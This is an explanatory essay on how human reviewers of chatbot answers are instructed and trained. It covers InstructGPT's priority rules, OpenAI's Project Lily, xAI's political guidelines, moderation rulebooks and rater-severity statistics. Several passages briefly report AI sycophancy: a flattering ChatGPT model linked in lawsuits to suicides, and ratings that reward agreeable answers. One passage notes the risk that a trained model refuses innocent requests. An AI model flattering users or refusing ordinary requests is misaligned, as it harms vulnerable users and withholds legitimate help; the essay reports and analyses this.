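An organisation can also ask reviewers only whether an answer has certain features, then work out the verdict itself. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Hadfield and colleagues (2023) found that people labelled the same things differently when they answered a factual question than when they judged whether something broke a rule.

Models that learned from factual labels found more violations of rules, including a dress code, than models that learned from people's judgments of violations, according to Community Jameel's *Algorithms are making important decisions. What could possibly go wrong?* Balagopalan and colleagues report that the choice of question can affect a model's performance more than the size of the dataset, which gets far more attention from developers.

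A likely explanation is that people make allowances when they know they are judging someone. A teacher asked whether a boy's shorts end above the knee will say yes, but if asked whether he broke a rule against short shorts, she may say no because the day is hot and the shorts are only slightly too short. A checklist that records the length of the shorts leaves out that allowance.

Two teachers could therefore agree on the length of every pair of shorts and still punish different pupils. Likewise, agreement among reviewers on factual questions does not show that they would reach the same verdict, let alone for the same reasons.

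The finding also complicates the scoring scheme in which doctors check factual criteria and the public decides how many points each is worth. The total score could be harsher than the judgment the same members of the public would give after reading the whole answer. An organisation that uses such a scheme should also have some of those people judge whole answers, and compare the results.

### One team, two orders of priority

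In the InstructGPT project, written guidelines changed which values reviewers applied. OpenAI told reviewers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

Ouyang and colleagues said the second order reflected what they really cared about, but that using it in training would have required difficult design decisions. A model would have had to learn when to refuse a request, and might have started refusing innocent ones. They also thought the right amount of refusal depended on the application.

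The published instructions for the final evaluation include a rule for trade-offs. Reviewers should usually rank the more truthful and harmless answer higher. They should prefer the more helpful answer only if all of these conditions hold:

- It is much more helpful.
- It is only slightly less truthful or harmless.
- The task isn't in a high-stakes domain, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

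Suppose a user has spilled red wine on a carpet and asks how to get it out. One answer gives six clear steps but wrongly adds that wine stains become permanent after an hour. The other is accurate but only advises blotting the stain and calling a cleaner. A reviewer should rank the first answer higher because it is much more helpful, its mistake is small, and the stakes aren't high.

Suppose the user asks how to stop her landlord from keeping her deposit because of the stain. One answer explains the procedure and drafts a letter, but gets the name of the court slightly wrong. The other is accurate, but only suggests seeing a lawyer. This is legal advice, so the reviewer should rank the accurate answer first. During the training stage, the same reviewer would probably have ranked the helpful one first, so she could have given the two answers opposite ratings in the same year without changing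 her own views.

Reviewers have to interpret all three conditions, deciding how much is "much" and what counts as high stakes. For borderline cases, OpenAI told them to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, and to use their best judgment. This puts a descriptive question among prescriptive instructions. OpenAI thus left the hardest cases partly to reviewers' own preferences, and these are often the cases where people's values differ most.

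All 19 reviewers who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that it was clear what they were supposed to do. But the review team disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons, so people can find instructions clear and still apply them differently.

### Guidelines at OpenAI, xAI and Google

Cox reported in September 2026 that contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily summarise what a ChatGPT user was trying to do, then criticise several versions of the reply and score each from 1 to 7. Internal documents that Cox saw show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. OpenAI also wants fewer emojis and more restrained, professional language.

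ChatGPT may write "I found some information", but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like", according to examples in Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. Contractors flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade accuracy, so they mostly judge the manner of a response.

The rule against flattery overrides some users' preferences as well as some reviewers'. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal for one update, and that such ratings can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI has good reason to resist that preference, since lawsuits have linked an earlier, very flattering model to several suicides. But when a contractor who likes a warm chatbot follows the rule and marks down an answer that the user also liked, the rating reflects OpenAI's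 view of what is good for the user.

These details come from documents, but the complaint that the guidelines keep changing and sometimes contradict each other comes from one contractor. Changes aren't necessarily a sign of carelessness. OpenAI also revised the InstructGPT instructions when they turned out to be confusing or inconsistent. Still, if a developer trains a model on ratings from before and after a change, the model learns from two different standards. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that Anthropic and Google also use human review of conversations.

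xAI gave its reviewers explicitly political guidelines, according to Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, a report from February 2025. A training document told the company's tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Sample questions included whether it is possible to be racist against white people. A second-hand summary, theprattperspective's *Grok AI*, adds that the expected answer was "a hard yes".

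Business Insider also spoke to seven current and former employees. One worker reportedly said they seemed to be training "the MAGA version of ChatGPT". The remark is evidence of how the guidelines struck someone who had to apply them, not of what they contained.

xAI's rules are more openly partisan than the known rules of Project Lily, but both companies decided what a good answer is and paid people to apply that decision. OpenAI's 2022 instructions weren't neutral either. They counted biased language against a group as harmful, and reviewers with different politics will disagree about which language is biased.

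Google publishes its guidelines for the people who rate its search results. The 2025 edition has 182 pages and added examples for rating AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in search results, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025). Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) has a section called "Raters Must Represent People in their Rating Locale". Search Engine Land's *Google search quality guidelines update emphasizes users of diverse backgrounds* (2019) reported that Google had also reminded raters not to rate by their personal viewpoint.

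A rater asked to represent local people has to predict what they want, rather than give her own opinion or apply a company's taste. In theory, this gives the most weight to the people affected. But even relatives often guess a patient's wishes wrongly, and a rater guessing what her neighbours want can easily attribute her own opinion to them.

Röttger and colleagues credit written guidelines with making the chosen standard visible, so that people can challenge it. This works only if outsiders can read the guidelines. Anyone can object to Google's search guidelines or to the excerpts OpenAI published in 2022, but the public learned about the Project Lily and xAI guidelines through leaks.

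### Facebook's move from standards to rules

Social media companies faced the same problem before AI developers did. In *The New Governors* (2018), the legal scholar Kate Klonick describes how Facebook's first moderators worked from a short list of things to delete and otherwise relied largely on gut feelings. Facebook later replaced these general standards with detailed rules.

"Drive at a sensible speed" is a standard, and "do not exceed 65 miles per hour" is a rule. A standard works well if the people who apply it have similar ideas of what is sensible. Klonick gives three reasons for Facebook's change from standards to rules: it had many more users and posts, its users came from more varied cultures, and so did its moderators. A moderator in one country might consider a photograph of a kiss indecent, while a colleague elsewhere might see nothing wrong with it. Facebook wanted both to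 reach the same verdict, so it wrote rules and trained moderators to follow them instead of their own cultural judgments. The moderators' guidelines ran to 300 pages by 2021, when a whistleblower shared them.

OpenAI made a similar change on a smaller scale. It first asked InstructGPT reviewers whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because the reviewers had to speculate too much about how people would use the answer. It then asked more specific questions, such as whether an answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

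Following a detailed rule correctly can still lead to the wrong decision. In 2016, Facebook removed a Norwegian writer's post because it included Nick Ut's famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. The photograph broke the rule against images of naked children. After protests, including from Norway's prime minister, Facebook decided that the removal was wrong and restored the photograph.

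A company can respond by adding an exception for historically important images. But moderators then have to decide which images are historically important, and a moderator in Manila and one in Dublin may well disagree about that too.

### Why a longer rulebook still needs interpretation

Some philosophers have argued that no rulebook can remove this problem. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to write a series of numbers by adding 2. The pupil does well up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012. When his teacher objects, he insists that he is continuing in the same way.

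The teacher could add a second rule to explain the first, for example that the pupil should do after 1,000 exactly what he did before it. But the pupil thinks he is already doing that. He could misunderstand the second rule as easily as the first, and any third rule as well. If people always needed an interpretation to follow a rule, and that interpretation needed another, nobody could begin. Wittgenstein thought people can still follow rules because there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't another interpretation, and that they acquire it through training and shared habits.

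John McDowell applied this idea to ethics in "Virtue and Reason" (1979). A kind person can usually tell what a situation calls for. McDowell argued that if she wrote down her outlook as a set of rules, however carefully, cases would eventually come up in which applying them mechanically would seem wrong to her. Her view of kindness would be the same, but the rules would never have fully captured what she knew, which is partly an ability to notice which features of a situation matter. McDowell rejected his opponents' assumption that a person can judge consistently only by following a formula she could in principle write down, arguing that even continuing a series of numbers doesn't work like that.

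xAI's guidelines illustrate the point. The company partly defined wokeness as being "aware of and actively attentive to important societal facts and issues". Read literally, this would require tutors to flag answers that pay attention to important facts. That presumably wasn't the intention, and tutors could only work that out from something other than the definition, such as what they knew about Elon Musk's opinions.

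Wittgenstein's example of the pupil shows that guidelines always depend on some unwritten understanding. But practically everyone who learns to add 2 writes 1,002 after 1,000, so people can agree almost perfectly as long as they share that understanding. McDowell's claim is more troublesome for an employer, because he expects ordinary, sensible people to meet cases where the code gives the wrong answer. He doesn't establish how often this happens, and probably couldn't with an argument of this kind.

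If he and Wittgenstein are right, guidelines rely on what reviewers already have in common. All 60 people in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues lived in the United Kingdom. The same criteria might produce less agreement among people from 20 countries, who would interpret them differently.

### Examples and precedents

An employer can accept all this and reply that she only needs a rulebook with few enough gaps. She can illustrate each rule with examples, settle each hard case once, and record the decision so that reviewers treat similar cases alike, much as courts follow precedent. OpenAI's researchers answered the InstructGPT reviewers' questions in a shared chat room, which could serve this purpose if someone kept track of the answers.

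*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that reviewers record which guideline they relied on for each item, information that is normally lost. If two reviewers disagree, the employer can then see whether they applied different rules or read the same rule differently. If neither can name a rule, the guidelines have a gap.

The experiment by Röttger and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much detailed guidelines can settle. Suppose the guidelines fully settled some posts, and reviewers agreed on the rest only as often as the group with the short definition did. Overall agreement of 93.7% would then mean that the guidelines settled about 77% of the posts and left 23% to personal judgment. If reviewers were instead evenly split on every unsettled post, only about 13% of the posts would have been unsettled. Some of the disagreement must also have been carelessness, which lowers both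 estimates of the unsettled share. Röttger and colleagues deliberately chose contested posts, so guidelines should settle a larger share of an ordinary day's work.

This is good evidence for the employer's reply. If she wants consistency, guidelines that leave an eighth of the hard cases open are far better than none. But the open cases are likely to be the ones where reviewers care most about the outcome and differ most in outlook. Reviewers who share a background may all decide these cases the same way, and then the agreement figures won't reveal that the guidelines left them open.

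The choice of examples also matters. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi complains that many of the document's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach anyone what to do when its principles conflict. The Model Spec is for models, but the criticism applies equally to reviewers' guidelines. An example showing that a chatbot shouldn't claim to be a chef, for instance, doesn't help reviewers choose between conflicting principles.

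### A chatbot that writes "we"

Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT that her mother died last month and that she still can't concentrate at work. ChatGPT gives a sensible reply that begins, "We all need time after a loss like this." A contractor reviewing the reply has to decide whether the word "we" means ChatGPT is posing as human.

The known examples don't settle whether the reply can say "we all". The phrase could be a figure of speech that no reader would take literally, or it could count ChatGPT among those who have lost someone, which would make it a softer version of the forbidden "I know what that's like". One contractor might give the reply a 6 and another a 3, and both could defend their score from the same guidelines.

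OpenAI could rule that "we all" is acceptable in general statements. As the employer expects, that would settle most similar cases, because contractors would recognise "we all make mistakes" as the same kind of phrase. But another reply might include the sentence "Losing a mother changes us." To decide whether the ruling covers it, a contractor has to know why OpenAI allowed the first phrase. Perhaps OpenAI allowed it because it wouldn't mislead anyone, but that depends on the reader. A lonely woman who has talked to ChatGPT every night for a year might take "us" to include ChatGPT.

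Contractors on Project Lily see a summary of the user's past conversations, which may show how much she relies on the chatbot. But even contractors who agree on how much she relies on it have to weigh the comfort of a warm sentence against the risk that she forgets she is talking to a chatbot. OpenAI could write a rule for users who seem isolated, but contractors would still have to decide who seems isolated. It could instead leave these cases to the contractors' own preferences, as it did with the InstructGPT reviewers, or have them practise on cases it has already decided until they can predict its decisions.

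## What practice and feedback teach reviewers

Calibration is practice in which reviewers judge the same items, compare their verdicts with reference answers or with each other, and adjust. Employers and language examiners have trained people this way for decades, so most of the evidence on its effects concerns job appraisals and essays, not AI.

### A calibration session, step by step

Suppose an organisation wants five new reviewers to score chatbot replies from 1 to 7 for how well they avoid posing as human. It might train them like this:

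1. The trainer goes through the guidelines and hands out 20 replies. Each reviewer scores them alone and writes down a reason for each score.
2. The trainer shows the reference scores. One reviewer gave "We all need time after a loss like this" a 6 and another gave it a 3, while the reference score is 5.
3. The group discusses the replies that divided it most. The reviewer who gave the 3 explains that "we" counts the chatbot among the bereaved, and the trainer explains why the organisation considers the phrase harmless.
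4. Everyone scores 20 new replies alone. They have to be new because people could simply remember the answers to the old ones. Anyone who is still far from the reference scores practises more or leaves the project.
5. Once the real work starts, the organisation mixes in replies that already have a reference score, without marking them, to see whether anyone's standard has drifted.

Research projects use parts of this procedure. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) tested how well language models comment on people's stories. Its reviewers completed a tutorial and then a quiz on three stories that experts had already judged. After every batch, the researchers checked how often each reviewer agreed with the others and how long each spent per story, and they graded the work of reviewers with unusual results by hand. They had other people redo about 360 responses from reviewers who failed these checks.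 *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) had people mark errors in machine-written text. Seven in-house annotators first marked the same 12 texts, which the researchers then used to select crowd workers and later to measure their performance. Of the 230 people who tried the qualifying task, 50 passed.

A few hidden items give only a rough estimate of one reviewer's accuracy. A reviewer who matches the reference answers 85% of the time in the long run will usually score between 70% and 100% on 20 items. It takes about 200 items to narrow that range to five points either way.

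Step 2, like a screening test, doesn't distinguish mistakes from differences in values. The trainer records the 3 as two points too low, whether the reviewer who gave it misread the guidelines or disagrees with them.

### Teaching a shared picture of good work

Personnel psychologists study how managers and assessors rate employees, and the training method they have tested most is frame-of-reference training. It is meant to give all raters the same picture of good, average and poor performance. The trainer defines each quality on the rating form and describes the behaviour typical of each level. The raters then score a practice case, often a video of an employee at work, and the trainer tells them the score experts gave it and why. A session can take less than an hour.

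For example, a trainer teaching people to review customer-service replies could show them one reply that apologises and arranges a refund, one that apologises without solving the problem, and one that argues with the customer. She would then explain why the organisation scores them 6, 4 and 1. A reviewer who thought the apology mattered most would learn that the organisation cares more about the refund.

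*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) compared frame-of-reference training with three other methods in a quantitative review of earlier studies. Rater error training warns people about common faults, such as leniency or "halo" (letting one good impression raise every score). Performance dimension training familiarises raters with the qualities on the form, and behavioural observation training teaches them to notice and record what people do. Frame-of-reference training improved accuracy the most, by an average of about 0.8 standard deviations. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis with over four times as many studies and found a smaller average effect of about 0.5.

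If accuracy follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.8 means that the average trained rater is more accurate than 79% of untrained raters, and an effect of 0.5 means that the average trained rater is more accurate than 69% of them. The later estimate of 0.5 is probably closer to the truth because it draws on much more evidence, and it is still a large improvement for such a short session.

By contrast, Bernardin and Pence reported in 1980 that warning raters about errors could create new rating habits and reduce accuracy. A rater who is told she is too lenient may mark everybody down, including the people who deserved their high scores. A developer who tells reviewers only that their scores are too high risks the same result.

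Roch and colleagues found that frame-of-reference training most improved two kinds of accuracy. The first is behavioural accuracy, or how correctly raters report what the person did. The second is Borman's differential accuracy, which is the correlation between a rater's scores and the experts' scores on each quality. The overall level of the scores doesn't affect a correlation, so a rater who scores everyone one point lower than the experts do still gets a perfect result. Raters may therefore learn to rank people correctly while remaining as strict as before.

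In these experiments, "accuracy" means closeness to experts' scores, which the experts often settled by discussing each case until they agreed. Those scores are a reasonable standard for whether a manager stated the purpose of a meeting. But for qualities like leadership or sensitivity, they also reflect the experts' views of how a manager ought to treat people. A trainee whose scores move closer to the experts' has partly become more observant and partly learned to apply the experts' values, and we can't tell from an effect size how much of the change comes from each.

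The method doesn't always work, either. In a randomised trial reported in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training, then had them assess trainees' suturing and knot tying. The training had no significant effect. A trial of that size could easily miss a moderate improvement, but surgeons may also already have such a firm idea of what a good knot looks like that a short course can't add much.

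### Raters grow consistent but stay strict or lenient

Language examiners have looked more closely at strictness. *Using FACETS to model rater training effects* (Cushing Weigle, 1998) studied eight experienced and eight new markers of essays for an English placement exam at the University of California, Los Angeles. Before and after training, they marked overlapping selections from 60 essays for content, rhetorical control and language.

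In Cushing Weigle's study, the new raters were stricter and less consistent than the experienced ones before training. Training narrowed the gap between the two groups, and most raters became more consistent with themselves, but significant differences in severity remained. A rater whose severity had varied from day to day might have become reliably severe, making her scores more predictable but no closer to a lenient colleague's. Because the study compared the same people before and after training, practice alone may explain some of the improvement.

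According to *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics*, Cushing Weigle wrote in an earlier paper that training "cannot make raters into duplicates of each other". Experience doesn't seem to do so either. Davis (2014) cites several studies in which essay raters became more consistent with themselves as they gained experience, but not necessarily with each other.

These differences also persist in a professional examination system. *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* (Eckes, 2005) analysed a German exam for foreigners who want to study at German universities. The raters were experienced language teachers. The organisers trained them with detailed guidelines, licensed only those who met strict criteria, and monitored their work. Even so, the 29 who marked the written section differed greatly in severity, though nearly all were consistent in their own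 marking. Eckes also cites research in which such differences lasted for three years in groups of raters.

However, the language-testing researcher Bijani reports that in most earlier studies, extremely severe or lenient raters benefited more from training than others and became significantly less extreme. That would help an employer whose main worry is a few outliers. But some of the change may be due to chance. Raters who look extreme in one round often do so partly by luck, for instance because they got weak essays, and would look more ordinary in the next round without any training. A study without an untrained group can't rule this out.

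### How to measure and correct severity

Cushing Weigle and Eckes both used a statistical method called the many-facet Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* gives versions for several kinds of score. For a simple pass or fail, it comes down to this:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = quality − difficulty − severity

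P is the probability that a reviewer passes the answer, and the left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of a pass. Quality is a property of the answer, difficulty of the criterion, and severity of the reviewer. All three are on the same scale, so raising severity by one unit has the same effect as lowering quality by one unit.

Suppose a severe reviewer passes an answer half the time. The odds of a pass are 1 to 1, and their natural logarithm is 0. For a colleague who is one unit more lenient, the logarithm rises to 1, so the odds are about 2.72 to 1 and she passes the answer 73% of the time. A colleague two units more lenient than the severe reviewer passes it 88% of the time.

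The harshest and most lenient raters of the written section in Eckes's data were 4.26 units apart. If a rater halfway between them, choosing between two neighbouring grades for an essay, would give the higher one half the time, the harshest rater would give it about 11% of the time and the most lenient about 89%.

An organisation can correct for differences in reviewers' severity if they judge some of the same items. Suppose two reviewers judge 200 similar answers, and one passes 100 (50%) while the other passes 146 (73%). The second is about one unit more lenient on the log-odds scale. A reviewer halfway between them would pass about 62%, and the organisation can adjust both reviewers' other verdicts to that level. Without shared items it can't make this correction, because a low pass rate could come from a strict reviewer or a bad batch of answers.

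In the German exam, the correction would have changed the final level of 183 of the 1,359 candidates (13.5%) in the written section, mostly downward, and of 17.1% in the spoken section, mostly upward. One candidate's essay was scored by the harshest rater and another fairly strict one. Their average score put the candidate at the second-highest level, but the corrected score was high enough for the top level.

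Preference ratings avoid this problem. When one reviewer compares two answers on the same criterion, her severity lowers both by the same amount and cancels out:

(quality A − difficulty − severity) − (quality B − difficulty − severity) = quality A − quality B

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two replies' scores, so a reviewer's severity doesn't matter for rankings like those in the InstructGPT project. It does matter for safety flags, pass-or-fail criteria and Project Lily's scores from 1 to 7. Each Project Lily contractor scores several versions of a reply, so OpenAI could avoid much of the problem by comparing only scores from the same person.

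Winsteps also describes two views of the rater's role. Organisers of school essay tests generally want raters to behave like "scoring machines", whereas medical raters behave more like independent experts. The Rasch model suits independent experts because it allows for each rater having her own stable level of severity. Eckes quotes McNamara, another language-testing researcher, who advised trainers to aim only to make each rater self-consistent, and to compensate for the remaining differences between raters afterwards. An AI developer could follow this advice and spend less training time pushing everyone toward the same average score.

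### Differences that no correction removes

The formula gives each reviewer a single severity for every answer, but a value difference usually depends on the topic. Suppose one reviewer puts candour first and another puts comfort first, like the two doctors in the earlier example. Both judge equal numbers of blunt and gentle answers that are otherwise equally good. The first is one unit more lenient than average toward blunt answers and one unit stricter toward gentle ones, and the second is the opposite.

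| | Blunt answers passed | Gentle answers passed | All answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 73% | 27% | 50% |
| Second reviewer | 27% | 73% | 50% |

Both reviewers pass half of what they see, so the Rasch model gives them the same average severity and the correction changes nothing. The cancellation in preference ratings doesn't help either, because the first reviewer will usually prefer the blunt answer and the second the gentle one.

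A statistician can detect such a pattern by checking whether a reviewer's severity varies from one kind of item to another. Eckes did this for the three criteria of the written section (overall impression, treatment of the task and language). Of the 87 combinations of rater and criterion, 33 departed significantly from what the rater's general severity predicted, compared with about four expected by chance. So even after thorough training, many raters seem to have kept their own ideas about which qualities deserve strict marking. The papers carried the candidates' full names, so Eckes also checked for gender bias and found none in the group as a whole.

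Detecting a difference in reviewers' values is useful, but correcting for it can misrepresent their views. If one reviewer is harsher on blunt answers and the other on gentle ones, subtracting each reviewer's extra severity makes both appear to pass the two kinds equally often, a view neither holds. The organisation would have settled a moral question by taking an average, and might not notice because the result would look like a routine adjustment.

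### Training people to judge AI text

Very few experiments seem to compare trained and untrained reviewers of chatbot answers. The closest evidence comes from a related task, distinguishing machine-written text from human-written text.

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues first gave untrained Mechanical Turk workers five short passages each (stories, news articles or recipes) and asked whether a person or a machine had written them. With text from GPT-3, the workers were right 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing. One worker thought a person must have written a GPT-3 story in which a pirate wanted to be at home with his wife and son, because a machine wouldn't understand that wish.

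The researchers then tried three short kinds of training on 1,170 new workers. One group got written advice to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar or style. A second group practised on three passages and saw the right answer with an explanation after each. A third practised on three pairs, each with one human and one machine text.

| Training | Correct answers | "Definitely" answers | Pay |
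|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | $1.25 |
| Written advice | 52% | 49% | $1.25 |
| Three examples | 55% | 65% | $1.75 |
| Three pairs | 53% | 53% | $2.25 |

Only training with examples improved accuracy significantly, and most of that gain came from the stories. The share of workers' comments about a passage's content doubled from 25% to 50%, so they had learned to focus on something more useful. But their confidence increased much more than their accuracy, so an employer who judged the training by how sure they sounded would have greatly overestimated its effect. Agreement between workers stayed very low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at most 0.11 under any kind of training.

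A more recent experiment, using a newer model than GPT-3, had a better result. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words each, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each participant judged 17 randomly chosen pairs. A randomly selected group learned after every pair whether they had been right, while the rest got no feedback until the end.

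Feedback significantly improved both participants' accuracy and their sense of how accurate they were. Without it, participants made the most errors when they felt most confident, but this problem largely disappeared in the group with feedback. That group started with mistaken ideas about how rigid or readable AI text would be, and learned from the results without being told what to look for.

It's hard to say why this worked better than the training by Clark and colleagues, because the two differed in several ways. Participants got feedback on 17 items instead of three, and they compared texts side by side, which earlier research had found easier. They also found their own clues instead of relying on the researchers' explanations. The amount of practice probably matters, and if it does, a calibration session with three or four examples is too short.

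In both experiments the feedback was factual, since either a person or a machine had written the passage. Practice seems to help less when the feedback is an opinion, as it often is when reviewers judge the quality of an answer. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), annotators trained for a semester, with homework and group discussion, to label evaluative language, such as wording that praises or criticises. Their agreement was still too low for their labels to train software reliably. None was a native English speaker, which may have made the task harder. The AI models in the comparison weren't reliable enough either.

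### What carries over from essays and appraisals

The finding about severity probably applies to AI reviewers whenever they give overall scores, because people's strictness or leniency isn't specific to essays, but the size of the effect may differ. Eckes cites Hoyt and Kerns's review of 79 studies, in which differences between raters accounted for an average of 37% of the variation in scores, and 49% when the rating called for inference. The corresponding figure for the HealthBench physicians was only 2.4%, though Hoyt and Kerns's figures also include raters' reactions to particular people. The physicians answered narrow questions, which presumably left less room for differences in strictness than a request for an overall impression would.

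A shared picture of good work should also help AI reviewers, at least when the work has a stable standard. A reviewer who has seen a thorough answer about a drug interaction will notice more quickly when another answer leaves something out. Untrained raters of employees tend to be too generous toward poor performances in particular, and training helps mainly with those. If AI reviewers are similar, trainers should include plenty of bad answers in the practice set, especially ones that look good at first.

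Such answers are also the main reason for caution. Students may try to impress their examiner, but developers adjust language models over thousands of rounds according to what reviewers reward. Wen and colleagues found that this can make wrong answers more convincing. A reviewer who has learned to spot weak answers by their invented references may trust a newer model just because its references are real. The workers who believed that machines write bad grammar made a similar mistake. Trainers of AI reviewers therefore need new examples whenever the model changes much, whereas essay raters can use the same training for years.

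Another difference is that language examiners can usually say what their exam is for. A university needs to know whether a student can follow a lecture and write an essay, and it can check later whether the high scorers manage it. The makers of a chatbot may want it to be honest, kind, brief and popular at once. When trainers mark a reviewer down for a tactful eulogy, no later result would show who was right. The personnel and language studies are therefore fairly good evidence that training can teach reviewers to apply a standard, but they provide little evidence about whether the standard is good.

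### When discussion produces agreement by deference

Discussion is the part of calibration most likely to help and most likely to mislead. If one reviewer notices an error in an invoice's total, she can show the others, who then change their scores for a good reason. But reviewers also change their scores because the speaker is senior, sounds certain, or decides who stays on the project, and the trainer sees the same rise in agreement either way.

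Suppose five reviewers each judge 70% of items correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them agree 58% of the time, and a majority vote of all five is right 84% of the time. If they all defer to the most senior of them, agreement rises to 100% but accuracy falls to 70%. Deference would beat the vote only if the senior reviewer were right more than 84% of the time. Real reviewers often make the same mistakes, so a vote helps less than this, but a perfect agreement score would still not show the accuracy lost through deference.

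Deferring to the most confident person isn't safer. In the experiment by Milička and colleagues, participants who got no feedback were wrong most often when they felt surest. They worked alone, so the experiment didn't test whether others would follow them, but other research suggests that people go along with a group even on easy questions. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged the length of lines after several actors had given the same obviously wrong answer, and they repeated that answer about a third of the time. They repeated it much less often when they could write their answers privately.

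When reviewers defer on questions of value, their ratings hide disagreement. If four reviewers defer to a senior colleague who prefers candour, the developer gets five ratings for candour and can't tell that three of the reviewers first preferred tact. A majority vote would have favoured tact.

A few habits reduce the risk. Reviewers should write down their scores and reasons before anyone speaks, and the organisation should keep those first scores. The most senior person should speak last. The trainer can read out the reasons without names, so the group hears each argument before it knows whose it is. A reviewer who changes her score should note the fact or rule that persuaded her, and one who isn't persuaded should be able to keep her score. If most of the group independently disagreed with a reference score, the organisation should check that score too.

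The second round also partly tests whether the discussion taught reviewers to notice something or whether they only gave way to others. If they only gave way, their scores should diverge again when they judge new items alone. But continued agreement doesn't prove that a reviewer changed her mind, because she may have learned to predict what the senior colleague would say and scored the items accordingly.

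## Whether training changes values or only compliance

A reviewer whose scores move closer to the reference answers after training may have come to hold the organisation's standard, or may only have learned to apply it. Suppose she used to like it when a chatbot wrote "I know what that's like", and now works on a project that forbids the phrase. She knows the standard if she can predict which replies the organisation would mark down, and applies it if she marks them down too. She holds it if she thinks such replies are worse and would still think so if the organisation dropped the rule.

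On an audited item, a reviewer who holds the standard and one who only applies it give the same rating, and the reward model learns the same thing from it. The difference can matter when the guidelines leave a case open, when no auditor checks the work, and when reviewers move to other projects, because they take their convictions with them. A reviewer who only applies the standard expresses the organisation's values in her ratings, but she still has a view of her own that someone could ask for. If she has come to hold the standard, her own view will match the organisation's.

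### How to tell the difference

| Observation | She only knows the standard | She applies it without holding it | She holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz on what the organisation would decide | Matches | Matches | Matches |
| Ratings she expects someone to check | May not match | Match | Match |
| Ratings she thinks nobody will check | Follow her own view | Depends on why she applies it | Match |
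| Cases the guidelines don't cover | Follow her own view | Follow her guess at what the organisation wants | Follow the organisation's reasons, which she shares |
| Her own opinion after leaving the job | Unchanged | Unchanged | Closer to the organisation's |

Most of these observations are ambiguous on their own. In cases the guidelines don't cover, a reviewer who is good at guessing what the employer wants will give the same verdicts as one who shares the employer's values. When nobody checks, a conscientious reviewer may still apply a rule she dislikes because she agreed to. Her opinion after she leaves the job is the best evidence, since she no longer has a duty or financial reason to support the rule. Even then, to tell whether training changed her views, an employer would need to know what she thought beforehand and how the opinions of untrained people changed over the same period.

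Suppose an organisation shows reviewers pairs of replies in which the warmer one falsely claims to come from a human. Before training, reviewers choose the plainer reply 40% of the time. After training on a rule against such claims, they choose it 90% of the time when they expect an audit and 75% when they don't. Six months after they leave, they choose it 50% of the time when asked only for their opinion, compared with a steady 40% among untrained people. An employer who looked only at audited work would see a 50-point rise, but only 10 points of it are a lasting change of view. Another 15 depend on the audits, and the remaining 25 come from a willingness to apply the rule unsupervised or from a change of view that has since faded.

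Nobody seems to have published a follow-up like this for AI reviewers, so the evidence has to come from other fields.

### Federal judges after an economics course

*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) studies a two-week economics course that the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges ran for US judges from 1976 to 1998. Business and conservative foundations helped fund the course, and the organisers paid for a beachside hotel. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended. The lecturers included both conservative and liberal economists, but a regular instructor recalled that the liberals had to teach topics where they could do little harm.

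Judges who sign up for an economics course may differ from those who don't. The researchers therefore left out judges who never attended, and compared each attender's decisions before and after the course with those of colleagues who attended in other years. In simplified form, they estimated

decision = judge + court and year + γ × (after the course) + remainder

where γ is the effect of the course. The "judge" term removes each judge's usual leanings, and the "court and year" term removes anything that affected the whole court at the time. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so trained judges shouldn't have received unusual ones. Until the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places and took them in order of application, so the year in which a judge attended was partly luck.

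| Outcome | Change after the course | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeal opinions | Up about 0.3 standard deviations | Fades in the long run |
| Votes against labor and environmental agencies | Up 16 to 17 percentage points | Votes may have been shifting before the course |
| Prison sentence after conviction | Up about 6 percentage points | Clearly visible for only about two years |

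The researchers acknowledge that judges may have chosen to attend when they were already becoming more conservative. Their method also can't measure long-term effects, because the judges in the comparison group eventually took the course too. Most decisions stayed the same. By the researchers' lowest estimate, the course raised conservative votes in economic cases by 5 percentage points from a base of 46%, so it changed about 9% of the votes that would not otherwise have been conservative (0.05/0.54).

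The sentencing result is the most relevant to reviewers because the course didn't emphasise criminal law. Judges apparently applied the general idea that harsh penalties deter crime to cases their instructors had hardly discussed. The increase was 8 points for crimes other than drug offences, but only about 4 points, and not statistically significant, for drug offences. The smaller increase may be due to Milton Friedman, who regularly lectured the judges on legalising drugs.

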